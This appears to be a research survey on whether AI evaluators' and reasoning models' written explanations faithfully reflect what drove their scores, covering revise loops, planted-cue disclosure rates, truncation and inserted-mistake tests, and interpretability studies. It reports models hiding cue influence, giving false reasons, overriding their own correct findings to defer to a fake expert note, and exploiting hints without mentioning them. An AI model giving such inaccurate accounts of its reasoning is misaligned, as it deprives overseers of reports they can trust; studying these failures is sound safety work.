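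In a further experiment, which resembles an editor's work in a revise loop, six language models read an explanation of a denial and chose which facts to change. When the explanation gave one true reason, 73% of their answers changed only the facts in that reason, and they addressed every reason in 1% to 4% of trials. When it gave all the reasons, they addressed every one in 11% to 96% of trials, depending on the model. An editor that cannot tell what else an evaluator objects to may likewise fix only the named fault.

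### From rule systems to evaluators

The proposition implies that if an evaluator rejects an essay for two separate faults and names only one, fixing the named fault will not reverse the rejection, even if the evaluator's reasoning is faithful. This is one possible explanation for why scores did not change in the 2025 loop by Ivanov and dan_moken.

Researchers can test for such separate faults if they have a list of suspected ones. They repair every fault on the list, confirm that the evaluator now accepts the essay, and then restore one fault at a time, keeping the others repaired. Any fault that brings back the rejection by itself is sufficient for it. Ten suspected faults would require 11 edited versions, whereas trying every combination would require 1,024. This method misses faults that matter only in combination, and it cannot be used if the evaluator still rejects the fully repaired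 essay. In that case, probably either the list is missing a reason or the repairs were not good enough.

A successful revision does not prove that the evaluator gave all its reasons, because changing one fact can remove several reasons that depend on it, even if the explanation mentioned only one of them. Arunkumar found that 23% of recourse-valid explanations were incomplete. Explanations can also include too much. One that cites every changeable fact is recourse-valid whenever recourse is possible, even if many of those facts are irrelevant. Arunkumar therefore also reported the share of cited facts that belonged to at least one reason. A revise loop needs a similar check on long lists of complaints.

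Other results apply less well. The models in Arunkumar's study explained decisions made by an outside program, whereas Pawar and colleagues tested models' explanations of their own decisions. Arunkumar's results therefore measure whether an explanation is correct and usable, not whether it is faithful to the model that wrote it.

The models could usually also read the rules, but an evaluator has no written account of how it scores. Without the rules, Gemma-4-31B's rate of recourse fell from 97% to 58%, and its rate on public housing fell from 100% to 15%. The results for the smaller models were mixed. An evaluator may be able to tell more about its own decisions than about an unseen program's, but high scores with the rules in view do not show that it can.

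Evaluators also tend to give graded scores, whereas a rule system only allows or denies. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that explanations that highlight features assume the model is stable over time, has only two outcomes, and never gives a worse result when a feature improves. An evaluator's scores can vary from run to run, and adding evidence to an essay could lower its score by making it too long.

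How much a graded score helps depends on how the evaluator combines faults. Suppose an essay would get a 9 without its weak evidence and poor structure. If the evaluator deducts three points for the evidence and two for the structure, the essay gets a 4. Repairing either fault raises the score, so a revise loop can detect both. But if the evaluator gives at most a 4 to any essay with either fault, repairing one has no effect, as in the housing case. A pass mark can hide progress in the same way. If the pass mark is 8 in the first example, better evidence raises the score from 4 to 7, but the essay still fails.

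## Planting a cue and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it

As the example of the school's name showed, a revise loop can miss a factor that the evaluator's reasoning leaves out. A planted-cue test looks for such omissions directly. A researcher adds a detail that should not affect the score, such as the school's name, and has the evaluator score the text with and without it. If the score moves, the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the detail. The usual measure is the disclosure rate:

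influenced cases whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all influenced cases

A case normally counts as influenced if the answer changed to the one the cue suggested.

### From biased prompts to reasoning models

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They biased prompts by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority or arranging worked examples so that the positions of their answers formed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought did not mention the bias.

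In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training that rewarded correct answers at first made the models disclose hints slightly more often, but further training didn't help. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

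Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer for a given question. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Others placed it in a fake answer key, the grading system's expected output, or a database that someone had accessed without permission. These five hints changed 10,276 answers. A sixth, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed too few to analyse.

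Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the influenced cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge probably applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

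Chance can also lower the disclosure rate. The hint about an earlier conversation appeared in 5,976 prompts and changed 650 answers, and the reasoning disclosed the hint in 35.5% of those 650 cases. Suppose 2% of all the answers would have moved to the hinted option just because the prompt had changed. Then the hint itself did not influence about 120 of the 650 answers, and the disclosure rate among the rest would be about 44%. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to each question would show how large this effect is.

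The result depends even more on whether the researcher reads the model's thinking or its final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in the models' thinking about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its thinking 93% of the time and never in its final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it may just be that a short final answer leaves out most of the thinking, whatever it contains. Either way, the gap matters for evaluators built on closed models, because users cannot read those models' raw thinking.

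### What counts as a mention

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) classified the same 10,276 chains of thought in three ways:

- **Phrase matching:** 38 search patterns look for wording such as "the professor suggested". The disclosure rate was 74.4%.
- **Phrase matching plus a panel:** three language models vote on the cases that the patterns miss. The rate was 82.6%.
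- **A single judge:** Claude Sonnet 4 decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The rate was 69.7%.

The overall rates hide much larger disagreements about particular hints.

| Hint | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Illicit access to the answers | 88.4% | 79.4% |
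| The grading system's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |

When the cue was the professor's opinion, the panel method counted 883 cases as disclosed that Sonnet did not, while Sonnet counted only 2 that the panel method did not. In a typical disputed chain of thought, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and says it reached B independently. The patterns count this as disclosure because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet does not because the text presents the professor's view as incidental.

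Both readings are defensible. A safety team that wants a warning that a cue was present can use the looser standard, but the stricter one seems better for judging faithfulness. The model chose a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. A chain of thought that mentions the professor only to deny being influenced is therefore misleading about what drove the answer.

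The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B falls from first of 12 under the panel method to seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. There are no human labels to show which ranking is more accurate. The 74.4% figure is also uncertain, because Young's breakdown by hint implies about 82% for phrase matching alone. The gap between the other two methods does not depend on that figure.

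### Where the cue arrives and how plainly it is stated

Most of these tests put the cue in the user's message, but a model working as an agent also reads emails, files and search results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared cues in the user's message with cues in this other material, using 15 open-weight models. The cues revealed a user's preferences, such as a political leaning, before the model answered a contested question. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees.

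The cue had the same wording whether it appeared in the user's message or in a tool's output. Explicit cues summarized the user's views, while implicit cues were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. A judge model checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer, which required more than mentioning the user's preference.

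Suppose that 50 of 100 answers match the user's preference and that the reasoning behind 20 of those states the decision. The rate of verbalised commitment is 20/50, or 0.4. The rate of unverbalised adoption is the other 30 matching answers divided by all 100 answers, or 0.3.

On all 15 models, verbalised commitment was higher for cues in the user's message than for cues in tool output, and higher for explicit cues than for implicit ones. OLMo 3.1-32B showed the largest difference between the two locations, at 0.77, and GLM 5.2 the smallest, at 0.08. Unverbalised adoption was higher for cues in tool output on every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. Poor comprehension does not seem to explain the results for implicit cues. All 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the preference more than 80% of the time, and the difference between explicit and implicit cues remained when the researchers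 compared cues that the models had rated as about equally clear.

Some of the matching answers may have been coincidences, though. Each scenario had a cue for either side, so a model that ignored the cues but still took a side would match about half of them. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched, depending on the type of cue. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had not taken a firm position without the cue, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If cues in tool output influenced fewer answers, a larger share of those matches would be coincidences, with no influence to disclose. The measured disclosure rate for tool output would then understate how often models disclose cues that did influence them.

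Instructing models to attribute all relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer had mixed effects. It narrowed the gap between the two locations in how often models adopted a cue without mentioning it on seven models, and widened it on four. On the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because they became worse at disclosing cues in the user's message. Telling models that a system would monitor their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects. More reasoning effort clearly improved disclosure on both GPT-OSS models but not on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on Inkling it helped with only one of the four kinds of cue.

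### Evaluators that do not mention labels

The same test works on evaluators, with labels as the cues. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and briefly explain each choice. The texts carried invented labels giving their date (1950 or 2025) or their source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown).

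On the factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other was labelled 1950. When the researchers swapped the labels, GPT-4o picked the first answer 42% of the time, a drop of 30 percentage points. Both judges also tended to prefer answers attributed to human authors over those attributed to language models, and language models over unknown sources. Their explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

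A larger study by the same group, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives some of its results.

| Judge | Label | Material | Shift in choices, in points | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
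| Claude 3 Haiku | Old or young author | Stories | 29 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

The labels affected the judge's choices more for stories than for factual answers, but the explanations mentioned them less often for stories (2% on average) than for factual answers (10%). Stories have no correct answer to check, so a judge may rely more on the label and may also be able to give a literary reason more easily.

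In the last row, Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but the label had almost no effect on its choices. This is the opposite error to being influenced by a cue without mentioning it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* similarly found that some judges mentioned citations even when they declared a tie, and calls this the difference between perceiving a cue and using it. A mention is therefore evidence of influence only if the verdict also changes.

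These studies counted mentions across all explanations, including those for choices that the labels had not changed. If a cue shifts choices by only 4 points, even a judge that always disclosed its influence might mention it in only a few explanations, so a rate of 0% is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. The same rate is strong evidence when the shift is 71 points. The format also discouraged judges from mentioning the cue. They wrote the choice before the explanation, and their instructions for factual answers were to consider correctness and clarity, so admitting that a date had swayed them would have meant admitting that they had broken those instructions. The judges were also fairly old models, so the strongest evaluators of late 2026 may behave differently.

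### Verdicts and explanations under five label conditions

Tapwal and colleagues varied labels more systematically, using a new set of 1,000 summaries and five small judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiments, a judge compared two summaries of the same document by the same language model. They were so similar that two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. There were five conditions:

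- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **True label:** summary 1 carries the label of a language model and summary 2 that of traditional software.
- **Flipped label:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible badges that contain no information about quality.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge decides with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and may revise.

The "true" labels were accurate only for pairs that came from the two sources. Here a language model had written both summaries, so any consistent preference must come from something other than quality.

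Judges gave a verdict with a brief explanation, assessed four criteria before deciding, or used the locked-evidence procedure, in which they scored only from notes they had already written. For Gemma-2-9B, the table shows how many times out of 1,000 it chose summary 1, chose summary 2 or declared a tie.

| Condition | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 540 / 460 / 0 | 97 / 63 / 840 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
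| True label | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Flipped label | 800 / 200 / 0 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
| Placebo | 960 / 40 / 0 | 540 / 220 / 240 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

Labels clearly affected the direct verdicts, and adding labels of almost any kind seems to have pushed the judges towards summary 1. All five judges chose summary 1 more often with flipped labels than with none, whereas a simple bias towards language models should have made flipped labels favour summary 2. The cause is unclear, since the summaries appeared in random order, which should have ruled out a preference for whichever came first.

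The reveal-after results are also hard to interpret. Judges giving direct verdicts changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after seeing the true labels, compared with 5% to 22% under locked evidence. But Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B revised 76% and 82% of their verdicts even though they had chosen summary 1 every time under both flipped and true labels. They may have been reacting to the correction itself, as if it implied their first answer was wrong.

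#### Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

A cue can also change the explanation without changing the verdict. For cases in which the blind and labelled verdicts agreed, Tapwal and colleagues measured the distance between the two explanations on a scale from 0 to 1. They report averages of about 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. By their formula, however, two texts with nothing in common would score about 0.5, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should score lower. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the study also defines.

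They also checked whether each explanation's wording leaned towards the label it was supposed to favour. An explanation that leaned neither way would score 0.5. The highest score was about 0.43, for Mistral-7B, and three judges scored 0.10 or less, so this measure provides no evidence that the explanations followed the labels.

Changes to style gave clearer results. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text to see whether judges would reward the extra length and describe it as detail. Padding moved 4% to 11% of direct verdicts towards the longer summary, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used wording that matched the cue. A judge that praises padding as "detail" has in a sense mentioned it, but as a merit, so a strict classifier and a lenient one would probably differ on whether that counts as disclosure.

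#### How far locking the evidence helped

Locked evidence was by far the steadiest procedure. With true labels, the shift towards summary 1 was at most one percentage point for any judge. With padding, the shift was at most two points, and the share of explanations that matched the cue fell to between 15% and 26%. Assessing criteria first made the judges more susceptible to padding than direct verdicts did, so writing reasons before the verdict is not enough to stop a cue from affecting it.

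Much of the steadiness came from ties, which made up 82% to 94% of the locked-evidence verdicts. Ties were the right answer for these pairs, so the result doesn't show whether the procedure preserves the ability to detect real differences in quality. Testing it on pairs with small but real differences would show this. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they describe resistance to cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

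### Evaluators that find the right answer and then defer

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four AI judges that could run code or query a database. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task. In the cued runs, the researchers added a note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the one the judge had given without the note. Although the judges could check the work themselves, the false note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

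In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, but failed the work because the expert had failed it. Three language models sorted such reversals by cause. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the judges, in 67% to 75% of reversals they investigated properly, stated the correct conclusion and then overrode it. The two open-weight judges more often stopped searching early or invented evidence.

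Brown and colleagues did not measure a disclosure rate, but their results suggest another way to detect a cue's influence. When a judge writes that every row arrived and then fails the work, its findings contradict its verdict, which a reader can notice without knowing about the note. This works only when the judge records its findings honestly, because a judge that invents a missing requirement gives a false account that is consistent with its verdict.

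The note's content also mattered. In a more detailed test with Sonnet 4.6, a note stating that an error was present had much more effect than one asking the judge to check for it. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Including irrelevant text as a control helps separate the effect of a cue's content from the effect of adding any text.

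An evaluator may also have good reason to consider a reviewer's note, since real reviewers are often right. When Sonnet 4.6 had been wrong without the note, adding it corrected the verdict 30% of the time. A one-line warning against deferring to earlier verdicts cut the harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut the corrections from 30% to 12%. Disclosing such a cue is arguably more important than disclosing an arbitrary label, because the reader needs to know how much of the verdict is the evaluator's own.

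### Cues and the factors that evaluators name

A planted-cue test can show that an evaluator's reasoning omits the influence of the planted cue. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful, even about other cues. In Young's tests, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% of influential hints overall but only 16.7% of those about its own earlier answers. An evaluator's reasoning could mention the influence of an expert's label and still omit that of a school's name.

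The test also gives little evidence about whether the factors the evaluator does name drive the score. Suppose an evaluator prefers an answer labelled 2025 and explains that it is clearer. When the labels are swapped, it prefers the other answer, again citing clarity. The label evidently mattered, and the explanation left it out. But the label may have made the answer seem clearer, and that impression may have decided the verdict. Clarity would then be a real reason, and the explanation would omit only what influenced the evaluator's view of it. Or the label may have decided the verdict directly, and the evaluator cited clarity only afterwards. The verdicts and explanations would be the same in both cases.

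Keeping the labels fixed and changing the clarity would help to tell them apart. If an editor makes the answer labelled 1950 easier to follow and the judge then prefers it, clarity probably influences the verdict, provided a generic revision doesn't have the same effect. In that case, the judge would have correctly failed the planted-cue test and correctly passed the revise loop.

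## Altering the reasoning, handing it to another model, or looking inside

Researchers can test whether the words of the reasoning helped to produce the score, the second of the two claims that faithfulness can involve, by keeping the judged text fixed and altering the reasoning. A revise loop can't show this because it changes the judged text, and neither can a planted cue, which changes what surrounds that text. Two related approaches are to give the reasoning to another model and to examine the evaluator's internal activity.

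### Truncation, inserted mistakes and paraphrase

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests that later studies still use. The tests used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged about four sentences.

- **Truncation.** The researchers cut the chain of thought off after each sentence, starting with no sentences at all, and ask for the answer each time. If the answer is the same after one sentence as after four, the last three probably did not affect it.
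- **Inserted mistakes.** A second model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error. The original model continues its reasoning from there and answers. If the answer doesn't change, it probably did not depend on that sentence.
- **Paraphrase.** A second model, which has not seen the question, rewords the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model finishes it and answers. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a reader could not see.

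In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The altered reasoning had 20% in place of 24%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Its answer clearly depended on the altered sentence.

The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Writing out the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning produced almost the same ranking of tasks. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and replacing it with rows of dots brought no benefit, so neither hidden information nor extra computation seems to explain why reasoning helped.

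Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model could often answer without it. A capable evaluator that can judge an essay immediately may also rely less on its reasoning. The exact figures won't carry over to 2026 models, which are trained to reason at much greater length.

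These tests can give misleading results. Truncation shows whether the model needed the reasoning, but a model that could answer without it may still use it when it is there. A model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it will give its original answer, even though it must have read the altered sentence to do so. Lanham and colleagues also point out that they could not verify their tests because they had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers.

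None of their tasks involved scoring a text, but the tests would be easy to adapt. If an evaluator writes that an essay's evidence is weak and then gives the essay a 4, an experimenter can change "weak" to "strong" and ask for the score again. If the score is still 4, the sentence about evidence probably had little effect on it.

### Judging without reasoning

The most drastic alteration is to remove the reasoning, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* did. Its evaluators normally explained themselves before giving a verdict, but in the comparison condition they gave only the verdict. The study used 650 questions with six answers each. Evaluators compared every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted how often preferences depended on the order or formed a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

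Most evaluators became less consistent without reasoning when the six answers came from models of very different ability. When all six came from the same model, and so were harder to compare, the effect depended on the evaluator. Qwen3-30B did 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 was about as consistent as before or slightly more so. This fits the earlier finding that more capable models depend less on written reasoning.

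But an evaluator's consistency doesn't show whether its reasoning is faithful. The evaluator could be equally consistent with and without reasoning and still reach different verdicts, in which case the reasoning would matter a great deal. Comparing the two sets of verdicts pair by pair would reveal this. Neither a fall in consistency nor a gain in accuracy confirms the stated reasons. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports such a gain, with models that reasoned first scoring 84.45 on a multilingual test of judging, against 75.57 for models that did not.

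Another result suggests that the content of the text matters too. When an evaluator wrote one set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair of answers to that question, the two kinds of inconsistency fell by 16.1% and 11.0%. Without fixed criteria, evaluators seem to have changed their standards from one pair to the next.

Tapwal and colleagues use locked notes to try to ensure that the score comes from the written text. The score has to come from the notes if the scoring step receives nothing else, but if the judged texts are still in the conversation, only an instruction keeps the evaluator from going back to them. Editing one note and asking for the score again would show whether the score follows the notes.

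### Inserting reasoning into a model's thinking

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted reasoning that the models had not written. They asked three open-weight reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had one item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers placed a reason for leaving that item out at the start of the model's thinking, and the model continued as if it had written the reason itself.

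Some of the inserted reasons for avoiding Einstein were extreme, such as hatred for humans, while others were plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused his name. Afterwards the researchers asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. An answer counted as an admission only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Item listed, nothing inserted | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Admitted extreme reason | Admitted plausible reason |
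|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text had a very large effect on the lists, but the models usually gave another reason for omitting Einstein, such as claiming they wanted a range of scientific fields. The true admission rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table, because the researchers seem to have asked the follow-up question after every altered run, including those in which the model had listed Einstein anyway and had no omission to explain. This would affect DeepSeek-R1's rate most.

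The experiment shows that text in a model's thinking can control its answer. It is weaker evidence that a model's own reasoning normally does so, because the inserted text was close to an order (one version ended with "NO Einstein"). Choosing items for a list is also a much simpler task than evaluating an essay.

The low admission rates matter for evaluators built on models with hidden thinking, because their visible explanations may also leave out what produced the score. A revision loop that uses the visible explanation tests only that explanation.

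Hao and colleagues also looked at the internal activity of Qwen3-8B as it explained its omissions. The activity partly matched a pattern associated with flattering or pleasing the user (correlation up to 0.56). They take this as a sign that the false explanations are systematic. The match would support that only if it were weaker when the model admits the real reason, since any reply to a user's complaint may be accommodating in tone.

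### How well such tests identify individual cases

Most of these results are averages over many answers, but someone reading an evaluator's report wants to know whether that particular report is faithful. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, tested how well 11 methods could tell whether an individual chain of thought was faithful. They collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, covering logic, general knowledge, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each one faithful or unfaithful, and about a third were labelled unfaithful.

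The main measure was F1, which is high only if a method flags most of the unfaithful cases and few of the faithful ones. The table gives averages for the four models, first over all four subjects and then for mathematics alone.

| Method | All subjects | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 | 25 |
| Paraphrase | 40 | 31 |
| Truncation | 41 | 31 |
| Inserted mistakes | 45 | 52 |
| A language model that reads the reasoning | 62 | 59 |

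The three tests that alter the reasoning did only modestly better than guessing. Inserting mistakes worked best in mathematics, where each step usually depends on the one before. In other subjects, a chain of thought often contains steps that the answer doesn't need, so changing one of them shows little about whether the reasoning is faithful. An evaluator's report on an essay is probably more like these chains of thought, because it tends to list several separate points.

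The language model's lead is less impressive than it looks, because it can look for the same signs the experts used. The experts could not see how the models had reached their answers, so they labelled the reasoning by what was visible in the text, such as skipped steps and contradictions. If a model wrote coherent reasoning but ignored it when answering, the experts would probably have labelled that reasoning faithful, and an alteration test that correctly flagged it would have been marked wrong. The benchmark therefore shows that the methods disagree, but it can't establish which is right about the models' actual reasoning.

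Removing the reasoning can also give a puzzling result when comparing whole models. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* examined questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The researchers expected that blocking access to the reasoning would change Qwen3-8B's answers more than DeepSeek-R1's, but it changed them less. They conclude that this measure is unreliable. The two tests may instead measure different things, since a model can mention a hint without needing that text to reach its answer. Measures based on how sensitive the answer was to each word did put the two models in the expected order, but with only two models, an uninformative measure would do so half the time by chance.

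### Handing the reasoning to other models

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, define faithful reasoning as reasoning that leads another model to the same answer. Their method works as follows:

1. A model called the speaker answers a question with a chain of thought.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
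3. Three other models, the listeners, receive the question and each partial chain of thought, continue the reasoning and answer.
4. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine answers that matches its own, whether or not the answer is correct.

Training Qwen3-14B on this reward alone made it cite hints that had changed its answer more often, by an average of 4.1 percentage points across four benchmarks. Its answers also became more sensitive to truncation on three benchmarks and to inserted mistakes on all four, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Separate training on correct answers more than reversed that loss but reduced the gain in hint citation to 2.5 points. On the two benchmarks where the researchers replaced the listeners with copies of the speaker, about three-quarters of the gain in hint citation disappeared.

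The researchers also trained a model directly to mention hints. It mentioned them more often than any other model, but its answers changed less than before training when the researchers cut its reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. A model can therefore learn to disclose an influence while relying less on its written reasoning.

#### Compared with a revise loop

The listener method and a revise loop both test reasoning by what another model can do with it. In a revise loop, the editor's changes go back to the original evaluator, whose new score can contradict its earlier reasoning. The listener method doesn't go back to the original model and measures only whether the listeners agree with it.

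This lets a persuasive but false account pass. Suppose an evaluator gives an essay a 4 because it is long, but writes a detailed criticism of three doubtful sources. The listeners read the essay and part of the criticism, find the criticism convincing and also give a 4. All nine answers match, although the sources did not affect the original score. In a revise loop, an editor would replace the sources, the evaluator would give the essay another 4 because it is still long, and the reasoning would correctly fail. A false account can also pass a revise loop, but only if the revision changes something else that the score depends on.

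Models do follow flawed reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared models' judgments of answers with and without the reasoning behind them. Weak judges were significantly more likely to accept answers, even wrong ones, when they saw the reasoning. Strong judges were more selective, but reasoning that seemed high-quality could mislead them too. Rewarding agreement could therefore teach an evaluator to argue well for its scores without reporting what produced them.

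*Faithfulness as Information Flow* distinguishes whether reasoning is sufficient for the answer from whether it is necessary, and listeners test only whether it is sufficient. The paper also defines reasoning as complete if, once the reasoning is known, the prompt gives no further information about the answer. The evaluator that secretly takes points off for a school's name gives incomplete reasoning, even if everything it writes affects its score.

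Listeners may also agree with the evaluator because they would have given the essay a 4 anyway, so the method needs the same kinds of controls as a revise loop: one where listeners see no reasoning, and one where they see reasoning about another essay. A fair test would also remove any sentence that gives the score away. Otherwise, an evaluator that opens with "this is a weak essay, around a 4" would get full marks before giving any reasons.

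### When the verdict forms

If a model settles on its verdict before it writes its reasons, those reasons can't have produced it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, looked for this in open-weight models that decided legal questions. After each sentence of reasoning, they estimated from the model's internal activity which verdict it would reach. They counted the verdict as settled from the first sentence after which this estimate stopped changing.

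In the main experiment, six models read the facts of a human rights case and decided whether they violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life. The researchers then asked about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment, without changing the facts. The verdict changed in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the question changed it in only 14% to 23%, so the choice of article evidently had some influence. The verdict should not change every time, because the same facts may violate both articles or neither.

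The verdict never settled before the model first named the article, but this is weak evidence that the verdict depended on it, because the prompt told the models to name their authority and they almost always did so in their first sentence. Once its verdict had settled, Qwen3-14B named the article again in 70% of cases, more than any other model, yet its verdicts were the least likely to change with the article. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts changed most often, but it named the article again in only 33% of cases. With 30 cases per model these figures are rough, but they suggest that repeating a reason is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it.

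On a task about US precedents, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the passage around it unchanged. At most 21.7% of the models' choices changed. Keeping the same choice could well be reasonable, since the passage still contained most of the legal argument. But an explanation that cites the precedent by name would mislead readers about what the choice depended on.

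### A shared scoring component and separate branches

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of five open-weight models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, acting as evaluators. The models did five tasks: judging grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, the sentiment of a review, and the quality of answers. Each model did each task in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a label such as "Yes" or "No".

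To find the parts that mattered, the researchers paired prompts that should get high and low ratings and traced which internal connections accounted for the difference. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of that difference. Some parts, which the researchers call the Latent Evaluator, were active in both formats. Other parts, mostly in the last layers, served only one format and seemed to turn the judgement into a number or a word.

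Two interventions tested this division. In the first, the researchers switched off the shared component, and the models could no longer rate texts properly. In four of the five models, this did less harm on nearly every knowledge test than switching off a random set of parts of the same size. The harm was still considerable in some cases. Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, while random removal lowered it to about 20%. In Gemma-3-12B, the component was more closely tied to factual knowledge.

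For the second test, the researchers recorded the shared component's activity while the model gave a text the top rating. They then copied that activity into the same model while it processed a prompt that normally leads to a negative label. If the component carries the judgement, the label should become positive. The table shows how often it did.

| Model | Grammar | Sentence follows | Similarity | Review sentiment | Answer quality |
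|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 4% | – | 0% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5% |

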